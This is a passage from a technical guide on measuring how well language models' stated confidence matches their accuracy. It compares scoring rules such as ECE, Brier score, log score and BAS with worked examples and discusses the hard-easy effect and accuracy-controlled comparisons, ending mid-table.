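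Judging each option separately also changes what counts as being right. Müller and colleagues had models mark each option as correct or incorrect, to avoid bias towards particular positions or letters. A model that rejected all four options would be right on 75% of its judgements without answering the question, so calibration on these judgements isn't comparable with calibration on chosen answers.

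For open-ended questions, the model can list several guesses with a probability for each. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked for five guesses in one of their four prompting strategies, and concluded that prompt design made less difference for reasoning models than for others. One probability for one answer is the simplest choice for a log that mixes question types. If all the questions are multiple-choice, asking for a probability for every option, totalling 100%, gives more information.

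### Reasoning effort

More reasoning can make a model more accurate without making it better calibrated. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy rose only slightly, ECE rose by much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Averaged over all five benchmarks, however, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, so the paper's claim that deeper reasoning increases overconfidence is too broad.

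Tao and colleagues, however, found that Qwen3 models of every size were better calibrated with their reasoning mode on than off. Across representative models, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Xia and colleagues found that the stated confidence of reasoning models was worse calibrated, with a higher ECE on all four datasets. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because they tested only two reasoning models, both small and from Mistral, while the other models included much larger ones from several developers.

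The type of question may explain much of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, where many questions take several steps and a model can correct mistakes as it reasons. Longer reasoning can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned, but it may produce a more persuasive case for a wrong guess. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by varying effort and question type across current models.

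A comparison should therefore test each model at two or more effort levels and on both kinds of question. Settings with the same name may not be equivalent, because each developer defines its own. To account for this, Mei and colleagues estimated how many tokens o3-mini used at each level and gave Claude a matching budget. Matching by either tokens or cost is defensible, but the log should record the amount each model actually used.

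### Sampling temperature

Researchers have studied temperature less than the other choices. Müller and colleagues held it fixed, and Kim and Kang always took the most probable token. Dai and Wang tried temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1 with two models on one benchmark. Higher temperatures made round numbers a little less common, but 88% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five at a temperature of 1. The advantage of the 0–20 scale didn't change.

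Temperature affects sample agreement much more than stated confidence. At a temperature of 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so agreement is close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. At higher temperatures, the confidence stated in a single reply is also partly due to chance. Repeating a subset of the questions would show how much a model's confidence varies when nothing else changes.

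### One prompt for all, or the best for each

The simplest way to treat models equally is to use one fixed prompt for all of them, as Tao and colleagues did. This takes little work and stops the evaluator from trying harder with a favourite model. However, a prompt that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage. Mei and colleagues gave models their own earlier reasoning and asked them to find flaws in it before stating a new confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

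Tuning the prompt separately for each model shows what a careful developer could achieve. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts and the evaluator chooses the prompts using questions outside the final test. Otherwise, the model with the most attempts has the best chance of a lucky score. Tuned results are also a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

A crossed design, which runs every model under several prompts, avoids having to choose. The table gives invented ECEs, in percentage points, for two models under four prompts:

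| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6–12 |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 5–14 |

An evaluator who used only prompt 1 would report that A was better by 4 points, while one who used each model's best prompt would report that B was better by 1 point. The full table shows that A was better under three of the four prompts and by 1 point on average, and that B was more sensitive to the prompt. A therefore has a slight advantage that depends on the prompt.

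The evaluator should choose the confidence prompts in advance and publish the result for each one along with the mean and range. Three to five prompts that real users might write are more useful than dozens of trivial paraphrases. To save money, the evaluator can collect each answer once and then request confidence in separate calls, one per prompt. Accuracy then stays the same across prompts, so any change in calibration comes from the stated confidence. To check that the separate calls haven't changed the result, the evaluator can request the answer and confidence in one reply for a sample of questions. Reasoning effort affects the answer as well as the confidence, so the evaluator needs to collect new answers at each effort level.

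### Refusals and unreadable replies

The evaluator also has to decide how to score the refusals in the log, and dropping them can flatter a cautious model. Suppose two models face 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. On the easy questions, both give 95% confidence and get 57 right, which is perfect calibration. Model A also attempts the hard questions, with 70% confidence, and gets 16 right (40%). Its ECE over all 100 questions is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Model B would have done exactly the same on the hard questions, but it refuses them. Its score depends entirely on how the evaluator treats the refusals:

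| Treatment of B's 40 refusals | B's ECE | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0 | Rewards refusing hard questions |
| Count as wrong, with 0% confidence | 0 | Rewards refusal, although accuracy falls to 57% |
| Count as wrong, with 50% confidence | 0.20 | The size of the penalty is arbitrary |
| Count as wrong, with 100% confidence | 0.40 | Treats caution like a completely confident mistake |
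| Ask again for a best guess | 0.12 | B may refuse again |

Counting a refusal as a wrong answer with 0% confidence makes it a perfectly calibrated prediction, so a model could get an ECE of zero by refusing every question. Comparing two models only on the questions both answered is fair to both, but it removes the hard questions, where the models are most likely to be overconfident. If many models are compared this way, one that refuses often could eliminate most of the test questions.

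Asking again is the best option, because it measures the model's confidence instead of making up a value. The original prompt should tell every model to give its best guess and a probability, even if the probability is very low. If a model still refuses, the evaluator can report its refusal rate, its calibration on the questions it answered, and how much the result would change under the harsher treatments. Safety refusals need a separate count, since a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous chemical may be able to answer correctly. If users will let the model abstain, it is also worth reporting its accuracy and calibration with refusals allowed, along with the share of questions it answered.

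Replies that a script can't read cause a similar problem. Kim and Kang dropped them, which left at least 89.8% of the replies in every combination. The lowest figure was for Ministral-3-8B on the misconception questions, where long answers often reached the 32-token limit before the model stated a probability, so the dropped replies were not a random sample. Tao and colleagues found a different distortion in their ratings of hedging language. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judging model tended to rate those replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the small models seemed better at recognising their own mistakes than they were.

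Most of these losses are avoidable. The evaluator can allow longer replies, accept harmless variations such as bold type, and request the confidence again if only the number is missing. Every model should get the same number of retries. Mei and colleagues publish completion rates beside their calibration results, so readers can see how much is missing. If a tenth of a model's replies remain unreadable, counting them could move its signed gap by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction, so a smaller lead over another model might disappear.

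## Scoring the log

Once a log holds every model's confidence and outcomes, the evaluator can reduce it to a few numbers. Different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In this invented example, models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
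| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

A gives every answer the same confidence, which equals its overall accuracy. B gives its stronger answers higher confidence than its weaker ones, but it is slightly overconfident about the stronger ones. Most users would prefer B, because they can use its confidence to find the 40 answers to check.

### The formulas

In the formulas below, c is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

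The signed gap shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall:

signed gap = mean of c − mean of y

The signed gap is 0 for A and 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03 for B. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a signed gap of zero.

ECE prevents this by grouping the answers by confidence and ignoring the sign of each group's gap:

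ECE = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, cₖ is their mean confidence and aₖ is the share of them that were right. A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.40| = 0.03, so A has the better score.

The Brier score compares confidence with the outcome one answer at a time:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)²

A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B's is 0.54 × 0.05² + 0.06 × 0.95² + 0.16 × 0.6² + 0.24 × 0.4² = 0.1515. Lower scores are better, so B did better than A.

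The logarithmic score, or log loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = mean of −ln(c) for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones

As with the Brier score, a lower log score is better, and B does better with 0.477 against 0.611. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer scores 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%, while its Brier score is never more than 1. Models often state 100%, so the evaluator has to cap confidence just below that and report the cap.

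AUROC measures discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs

All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and 708 are ties, which count half, so B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.786.

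### Why ECE favours the less informative model

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. It is strictly proper if stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes worsens the expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the name to 1968 and the general idea to at least 1952.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If a model has probability p of being right and states c, its expected score is

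p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Stating a different confidence doesn't change p(1 − p), and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The slope of its expected value, −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose an evaluator used the plain distance |c − y| instead of its square. A model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 at a stated confidence of 70%, but 0.30 at 100%. It would get its best expected score by stating 100% whenever its chance of being right was above 50%.

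ECE scores a whole set of answers, so the definition doesn't apply to it directly, but we can still test whether honest reports get the best expected score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 40. If it reports those numbers, its expected ECE is about 0.043, because chance moves the share of correct answers in each group away from 90% and 40%. If it reports 70% every time, its expected ECE is only about 0.031, because some of that random variation cancels out when all 100 answers are in one group. The model can therefore improve its expected ECE by reporting the same confidence for every question, even when it could report the true chances. With unlimited questions, both strategies would have an ECE of zero, so ECE still wouldn't favour the more useful one. The expected Brier score is better for the honest report (0.15)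 than for the flat one (0.21).

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into parts for calibration and informativeness. The derivation starts with the nₖ answers that share one stated confidence, cₖ. A share aₖ of them are right, so their mean squared error is

aₖ(1 − cₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)cₖ² = (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

This is the same algebra as before, with the observed share in place of the probability. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by wₖ = nₖ / N, gives

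Brier score = sum of wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² + sum of wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

If a is the overall accuracy, the last sum equals a(1 − a) minus the sum of wₖ(aₖ − a)². Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the sum of wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)², the weighted squared gap between confidence and the share right. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the sum of wₖ(aₖ − a)². It is high when the share right differs a lot between confidence levels, so higher is better.
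- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on accuracy.

Both models have an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A's reliability and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.21. For B:

reliability = 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.40)² = 0.0015

resolution = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.70)² = 0.06

Brier score = 0.0015 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.1515

ECE measures only B's miscalibration, which worsens its score by 0.0015. B's ability to separate strong answers from weak ones improves the score by 40 times as much.

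Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the same terms can be found by subtracting one score from another. Changing B's 95% to 90%, to match the results, would lower its Brier score from 0.1515 to 0.15. The difference of 0.0015 is the reliability term, which is how much perfect recalibration would lower the score. A model that always states its overall accuracy scores 0.21, so the resolution is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. This method also works for other scores. For the logarithmic score, B's reliability term is 0.012 and its resolution is 0.147.

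Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination. Their forecasters predict the same events, so they have the same uncertainty term. In a log of answers, the uncertainty term depends on each model's own accuracy, so the rule holds only for equally accurate models.

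Evaluators sometimes compute a skill score, 1 − Brier score / uncertainty, which is 0 for A and 0.28 for B. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, but Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### The same failure in a real benchmark

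A small benchmark on bird classification produced the same kind of misleading result. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic for low, middle and high estimates of the number of species in various genera, families and orders. The subject suits a calibration test because models should know something about it, yet taxonomists regularly split and merge species.

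GPT-4o was the best calibrated of the six by ECE alone, but its confidence and accuracy hardly varied and happened to match, as with model A. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest average errors. Opus also had the best overall continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for numerical forecasts. Another version of the post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, reports that Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than every other model on the groups whose classification is undisputed.

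The test had only 54 questions per model, too few to distinguish the best ones. DanRKAlex estimated that comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus would take a sample of about 1,000, and comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus more than 3,000. The exact order of the six models is therefore weak evidence about which is better calibrated. GPT-4o's first place is still a useful warning about ECE, which can favour a model with flat confidence even in a larger sample.

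The problem also affects token confidence. Müller and colleagues warn that when a model's confidence scores cluster in a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects the model's accuracy. If the range is close to that accuracy, ECE is misleadingly low. They therefore publish every ECE with a calibration plot, which shows the share of answers that were right at each confidence level.

### Bins and small samples

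A and B use only three confidence values between them, so each value can have its own group. Token confidence can take almost any value, so evaluators usually sort it into bins. The most common choice is 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

The choice of bins can change the result because opposite errors cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model says 81% on 50 answers and gets 45 right (90%), then says 89% on another 50 and gets 40 right (80%). A bin from 80% to 90% has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 85%, so ECE is 0. If the evaluator splits that bin at 85%, ECE is 0.09. Round numbers also cause problems because they often lie on the edge between two bins. With ten equal bins, an answer at 90% confidence could go into the bin above or the bin below, depending on the software.

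Small samples usually inflate ECE, because chance pushes the share of correct answers in a bin above or below its true value and ECE counts both as error. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 70% confidence has an average ECE of about 11 percentage points with 10 answers, 3.6 with 100 and 1.2 with 1,000. Using more bins adds noise because each bin holds fewer answers, but with fewer bins, more errors cancel out within each one.

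Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time. ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it matters most when comparing the best-calibrated ones. For miscalibrated models, ECE could also be too low. The best number of bins grew with the sample size.

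Murphy's terms have similar problems. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three terms add up to the Brier score only if every forecast in a bin has the same value. Otherwise, two more terms are needed for the variation within bins. In their example of sea temperature forecasts, the sum of the three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Siegert's subtraction method avoids the mismatch, but small samples still cause bias. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split computed from observed data overstates how good the score could be after recalibration.

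One remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers. With 300 answers and ten bins, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and puts 30 in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that this gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins. They also proposed using the largest number of bins for which the share of correct answers never falls as confidence rises. For ten image classifiers, they checked whether the recalibration method that scored best on each measure was also the best by their closest estimate of the true calibration error. It was in three cases with ordinary ECE and in seven with the new measure. Equal-mass bins are less suitable for stated confidence, because hundreds of answers may share the same value. It is simpler to group such answers by value and combine the rare values under a rule set in advance.

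Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a moving average that gives nearby confidence values the most weight. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) proposes it partly to fix ECE's sudden jumps. Suppose a model says 50% on two answers, one right and one wrong. If we group answers by stated confidence, its ECE is 0. If the model instead says 49.9% on the right answer and 50.1% on the wrong one, each answer forms its own group and ECE jumps to 0.501, while smoothed ECE barely changes.

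The width of the moving average matters as much as the width of a bin, but the evaluator doesn't choose it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the software searches for the width that equals the resulting smoothed ECE. In one example from Błasiok and Nakkiran, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smoothed ECE was 0.138. However, smoothing doesn't help with flat confidence, so A would still score 0. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed plots made it hard to compare two recalibration methods, because they didn't show sharpness (roughly, how decisive the predictions are).

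To estimate how much of a model's ECE could be luck, the evaluator can simulate a calibrated reference. The simulation keeps the model's stated confidences but replaces the outcomes with random ones, so that an answer at 95% confidence is right with probability 0.95. The evaluator calculates ECE with the same bins and repeats the process thousands of times. For B, the simulated ECE averages about 0.038, which is higher than its actual ECE of 0.03, so the log provides no real evidence that B is miscalibrated. For A, the average is about 0.036, so its ECE of exactly 0 is partly luck. A's lead of 0.03 over B is smaller than the average ECE that chance alone would produce for either model.

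### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

ECE also treats a few extreme mistakes like many mild ones. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how useful confidence is for deciding whether to answer or abstain.

Each user has a threshold t, and the model answers only if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 90%. BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives a simple formula for each answer:

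- c if the answer is right
- c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

BAS is the mean score over all answers, and higher is better. If a model states confidence c and has probability p of being right, its expected score is c + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c). The expected score is highest when c = p, so BAS is strictly proper. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.4 at 90% and −3.6 at 99%.

B has a better BAS than A, 0.43 to 0.34. Suppose B had instead said 90% on 30 of its stronger answers and 100% on the other 30, with three wrong in each group. Its ECE would still be 0.03, and its Brier score would rise only from 0.1515 to 0.153. But its BAS, with confidence capped at 99.99% as in the paper, would fall to 0.26, below A's, mostly because of the three wrong answers given at 100%.

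Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between real models. They tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions and competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and ECE (68.1% and 68.8%). They also ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

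A model that gives 0% confidence to everything, and so never answers, has a BAS of 0. All 12 models scored below 0 on SimpleQA. Recalibrating Llama's confidence cut its ECE to 1.5% but raised its BAS only to 0.024. A model with Llama's accuracy that gave 19.4% confidence to every answer would score about 0.020. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but Llama's confidence still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

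The logarithmic score penalizes most of the same mistakes as BAS. In the altered example, B's logarithmic score rises to 0.64, which is also worse than A's. Wu and colleagues found the two scores highly correlated across their models and tests. They differ mainly in how they treat underconfidence. If a model gets one answer right and one wrong, its logarithmic score is the same whether it states 99.9% confidence both times or 0.1% both times, but its BAS is −2.45 in the first case and almost 0 in the second. BAS suits a user who can easily check or skip a question. It is too lenient on underconfidence if abstaining causes harm, for example because a patient then waits a week for a specialist.

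Both scores depend heavily on the cap. Gemini 3.1 Pro was often wrong at 100% confidence in Dai and Wang's tests, so raising the cap from 99.99% to 99.9999% would lower its BAS by about 0.66, even with the same answers. Every model in a comparison therefore needs the same cap, preferably one the evaluator sets in advance.

### What to report

No single score covers calibration, discrimination and extreme mistakes separately. A minimum report would contain these numbers, with A and B as examples:

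| Number | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of answers | How often is the model right, and on how much evidence? | 70% of 100 | 70% of 100 |
| Signed gap | Is it overconfident or underconfident overall? | 0 | +0.03 |
| ECE (simulated reference) | How far is confidence from the share right, and could luck explain it? | 0 (0.036) | 0.03 (0.038) |
| Brier score | How good are the probabilities overall? | 0.21 | 0.1515 |
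| Reliability | How much does miscalibration cost? | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Resolution | How much does varying the confidence help? | 0 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? | 0.5 | 0.786 |
| BAS or logarithmic score | Are there very confident mistakes? | 0.34 or 0.611 | 0.43 or 0.477 |

The evaluator should also state the grouping rule and the cap, and publish a calibration plot showing how many answers fall at each confidence level. If there is room for only one score, the Brier score is the safest for comparing models of similar accuracy, because it is strictly proper and needs no bins or cap.

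## Separating calibration from accuracy and difficulty

Most comparisons are between a stronger model and a weaker one, or between a model's results on easy questions and on hard ones. A difference in ECE or Brier score can then come from accuracy or difficulty as well as from how well each model judges its own answers.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, trace it to 1977 work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. People in those studies were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% of questions right, and underconfident on easier sets. Each question had two possible answers, so confidence ran from 50% to 100%, and 75% was the middle of the scale.

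The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it usually changes less than accuracy does. In this invented example, a model's confidence moves only half as far as its accuracy:

| Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy | 96% | 88% | −8 points |

This model has no general tendency towards high or low confidence, but an evaluator would call it overconfident after giving it only the hard test and underconfident after giving it only the easy one.

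Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out exactly when the effect appears. Across a series of tests, let d be the accuracy on each test and f the mean confidence. The signed gap is f − d, and its covariance with accuracy is

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

A negative value means the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. This happens whenever mean confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each point of accuracy. In the table, mean confidence rises by half a point.

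Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually meet this condition, because every test has a limited number of questions. Juslin and colleagues give an example of four tests on which confidence and true accuracy are both 75%, but luck makes the observed accuracy 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The signed gaps (confidence minus observed accuracy) are therefore −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, and the tests with lower scores seem to show overconfidence. Bad luck lowers accuracy and raises the gap by the same amount. Merkle concludes that nearly all judges will show a hard-easy effect in realistic experiments, so its presence doesn't distinguish good judges from bad ones. The size of the effect may still be informative.

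Juslin and colleagues found in data from their own laboratory that overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy fell. They then corrected for chance errors in accuracy and for the ends of the confidence scale, where a person who is certain can only err downwards. The slope shrank to 0.20, and its 95% interval included zero.

The choice of questions also affects measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of results on general knowledge. Mean confidence was 73% whether researchers had sampled the questions at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, or had chosen them in some other way. Accuracy was 72% on the random samples and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 and 9 percentage points respectively. Juslin and colleagues suggest that test writers favour surprising facts, for which reasoning that usually works gives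 the wrong answer. A benchmark developer who keeps only the questions that earlier models got wrong could similarly increase a newer model's measured overconfidence.

### Eleven language models

Language models show a similar pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. The gap varied widely between question sets, as the results for two OpenAI models show:

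| Question set | GPT-4o: accuracy | Confidence | Gap | o3: accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (LSAT) | 36% | 86% | +50 | 97% | 82% | −15 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | +8 | 86% | 83% | −3 |
| Science (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | −5 | 98% | 83% | −15 |
| Reading (SAT) | 93% | 79% | −14 | 98% | 76% | −22 |

GPT-4o was extremely overconfident on the logic problems and underconfident on the reading questions. The logic problems were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3, a reasoning model, so an evaluator can't tell much from a benchmark's name about how difficult it is for a particular model. An evaluator who had only the logic problems would have found GPT-4o badly overconfident and o3 underconfident.

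These sets also differ in subject and format, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from difficulty. To measure that, Michael and colleagues needed questions that varied in difficulty and little else.

### LifeEval and known probabilities

Their test, LifeEval, consists of questions about how long a person will live. A typical question asks the model to guess the age at death of a man who has reached 25, and to give the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. The questions vary by the person's sex and current age and by the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

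The true probability comes from US life tables, which give qᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age i will die before the next birthday. If the person has already reached age a, the calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the yearly chances of survival to get the chance of reaching age i: Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁).
2. Multiply by the chance of dying at that age, which gives Sᵢqᵢ.
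3. For a guess of k years and a permitted error of r years, add up Sᵢqᵢ for every age from k − r to k + r.

Suppose a woman has reached 98, and the chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100, for someone who reaches each age, are 30%, 32% and 35% (invented figures). A model guesses that she will die at 99, and the guess counts as right if it is within one year. The probability that it is right is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.69. If the model states 80% confidence, it is overconfident by 11 percentage points. We can calculate this score before she dies, and it doesn't depend on when she does.

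The life tables also show which guess has the best chance of being right. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus that chance, so it doesn't depend on which models are tested.

When the permitted error was one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Chance errors in accuracy can't explain this result, because the true probabilities come from life tables. Noise in the stated confidence could explain it, since a model that should say 10% has much more room to err upwards than downwards.

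LifeEval also nearly removes accuracy as an explanation for differences between models. Over the whole test, ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the best possible average of 56.8%. Their ECEs ranged from 0.025 to 0.267. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
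| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope is how many points overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. A slope near 1, like Claude 3 Haiku's, means that confidence hardly changes as the questions get harder. The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate model, at 48.4%, but its ECE of 0.142 was lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Haiku.

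Some models may have memorised the life tables. A judging model found strong evidence that specific values from the tables were used in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and in none of Claude 3 Haiku's. Part of the difference between those two models may therefore come from their training data. Memorisation can't explain every good result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a low ECE and only one reply with such evidence. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the replies with no sign of memorisation, although this left just 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

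The LifeEval paper acknowledges that its task is unusual and that the results may not generalise. The task tests uncertainty about how long people live, while most entries in an epistemic log concern whether the model knows a fact or has solved a problem. A model could be good at estimating life expectancy and still be poor at spotting gaps in its own knowledge.

### How accuracy changes the raw scores

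On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows the true probabilities, and accuracy can differ greatly between models. Suppose two models give 0.9 confidence to every answer. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. With only one confidence value, ECE is the distance between confidence and accuracy:

|0.9 − 0.8| = 0.1 and |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3

The Brier score changes in the same direction. If a model always states confidence q and has accuracy a, its score is

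a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

When q is above 0.5, a higher accuracy always lowers this score. The two models score 0.17 and 0.33.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove that this can also happen when confidence varies. They imagine two models with the same spread of confidence on right answers, averaging μ₁, and the same spread on wrong answers, averaging μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy:

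ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With averages of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, ECE is 0.13 at 80% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%.

Whether this is a flaw in ECE depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A user who takes 90% confidence at face value will be misled much more often by the less accurate model, and ECE correctly reflects that. But the more accurate model's lower ECE doesn't mean it is better at judging its own answers, because both models give 90% confidence on every question.

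### Matching models on their outcomes

Yang and colleagues propose a method called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), which recalculates ECE and the Brier score in three ways, or "views":

- **Instance-aligned.** Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Both models then have the same accuracy, which is the number both got right divided by the number kept.
- **Distribution-aligned.** Keep every question, but reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the accuracies are a and b, with a the higher, each right answer gets a weight of b/a and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − b)/(1 − a). These weights then apply throughout the calculation of ECE or the Brier score.
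- **Candidate-aligned.** Pool the two models' answers to each question, and ask both models how likely each answer in the pool is to be right. If e is a model's confidence in a pooled answer and y is 1 or 0, its Brier score is the mean of (e − y)² over all the pooled answers.

They applied ACE to eight pairs of open models or settings. Three pairs compared a small model with a larger one, and five compared the same model with more and less reasoning. Each pair answered questions from five datasets, with three measures of confidence: stated confidence, sample agreement, and the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true or false. With two scores and three views, this made 720 comparisons.

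In 265 of these (37%), the model with the better raw score had the worse score under ACE. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points, but they didn't keep becoming more common as the difference grew.

One pair shows how the views can differ. These are the ECEs for stated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

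| Model | Accuracy | Raw | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 32.8% | 27.0% | 32.8% | 28.4% |
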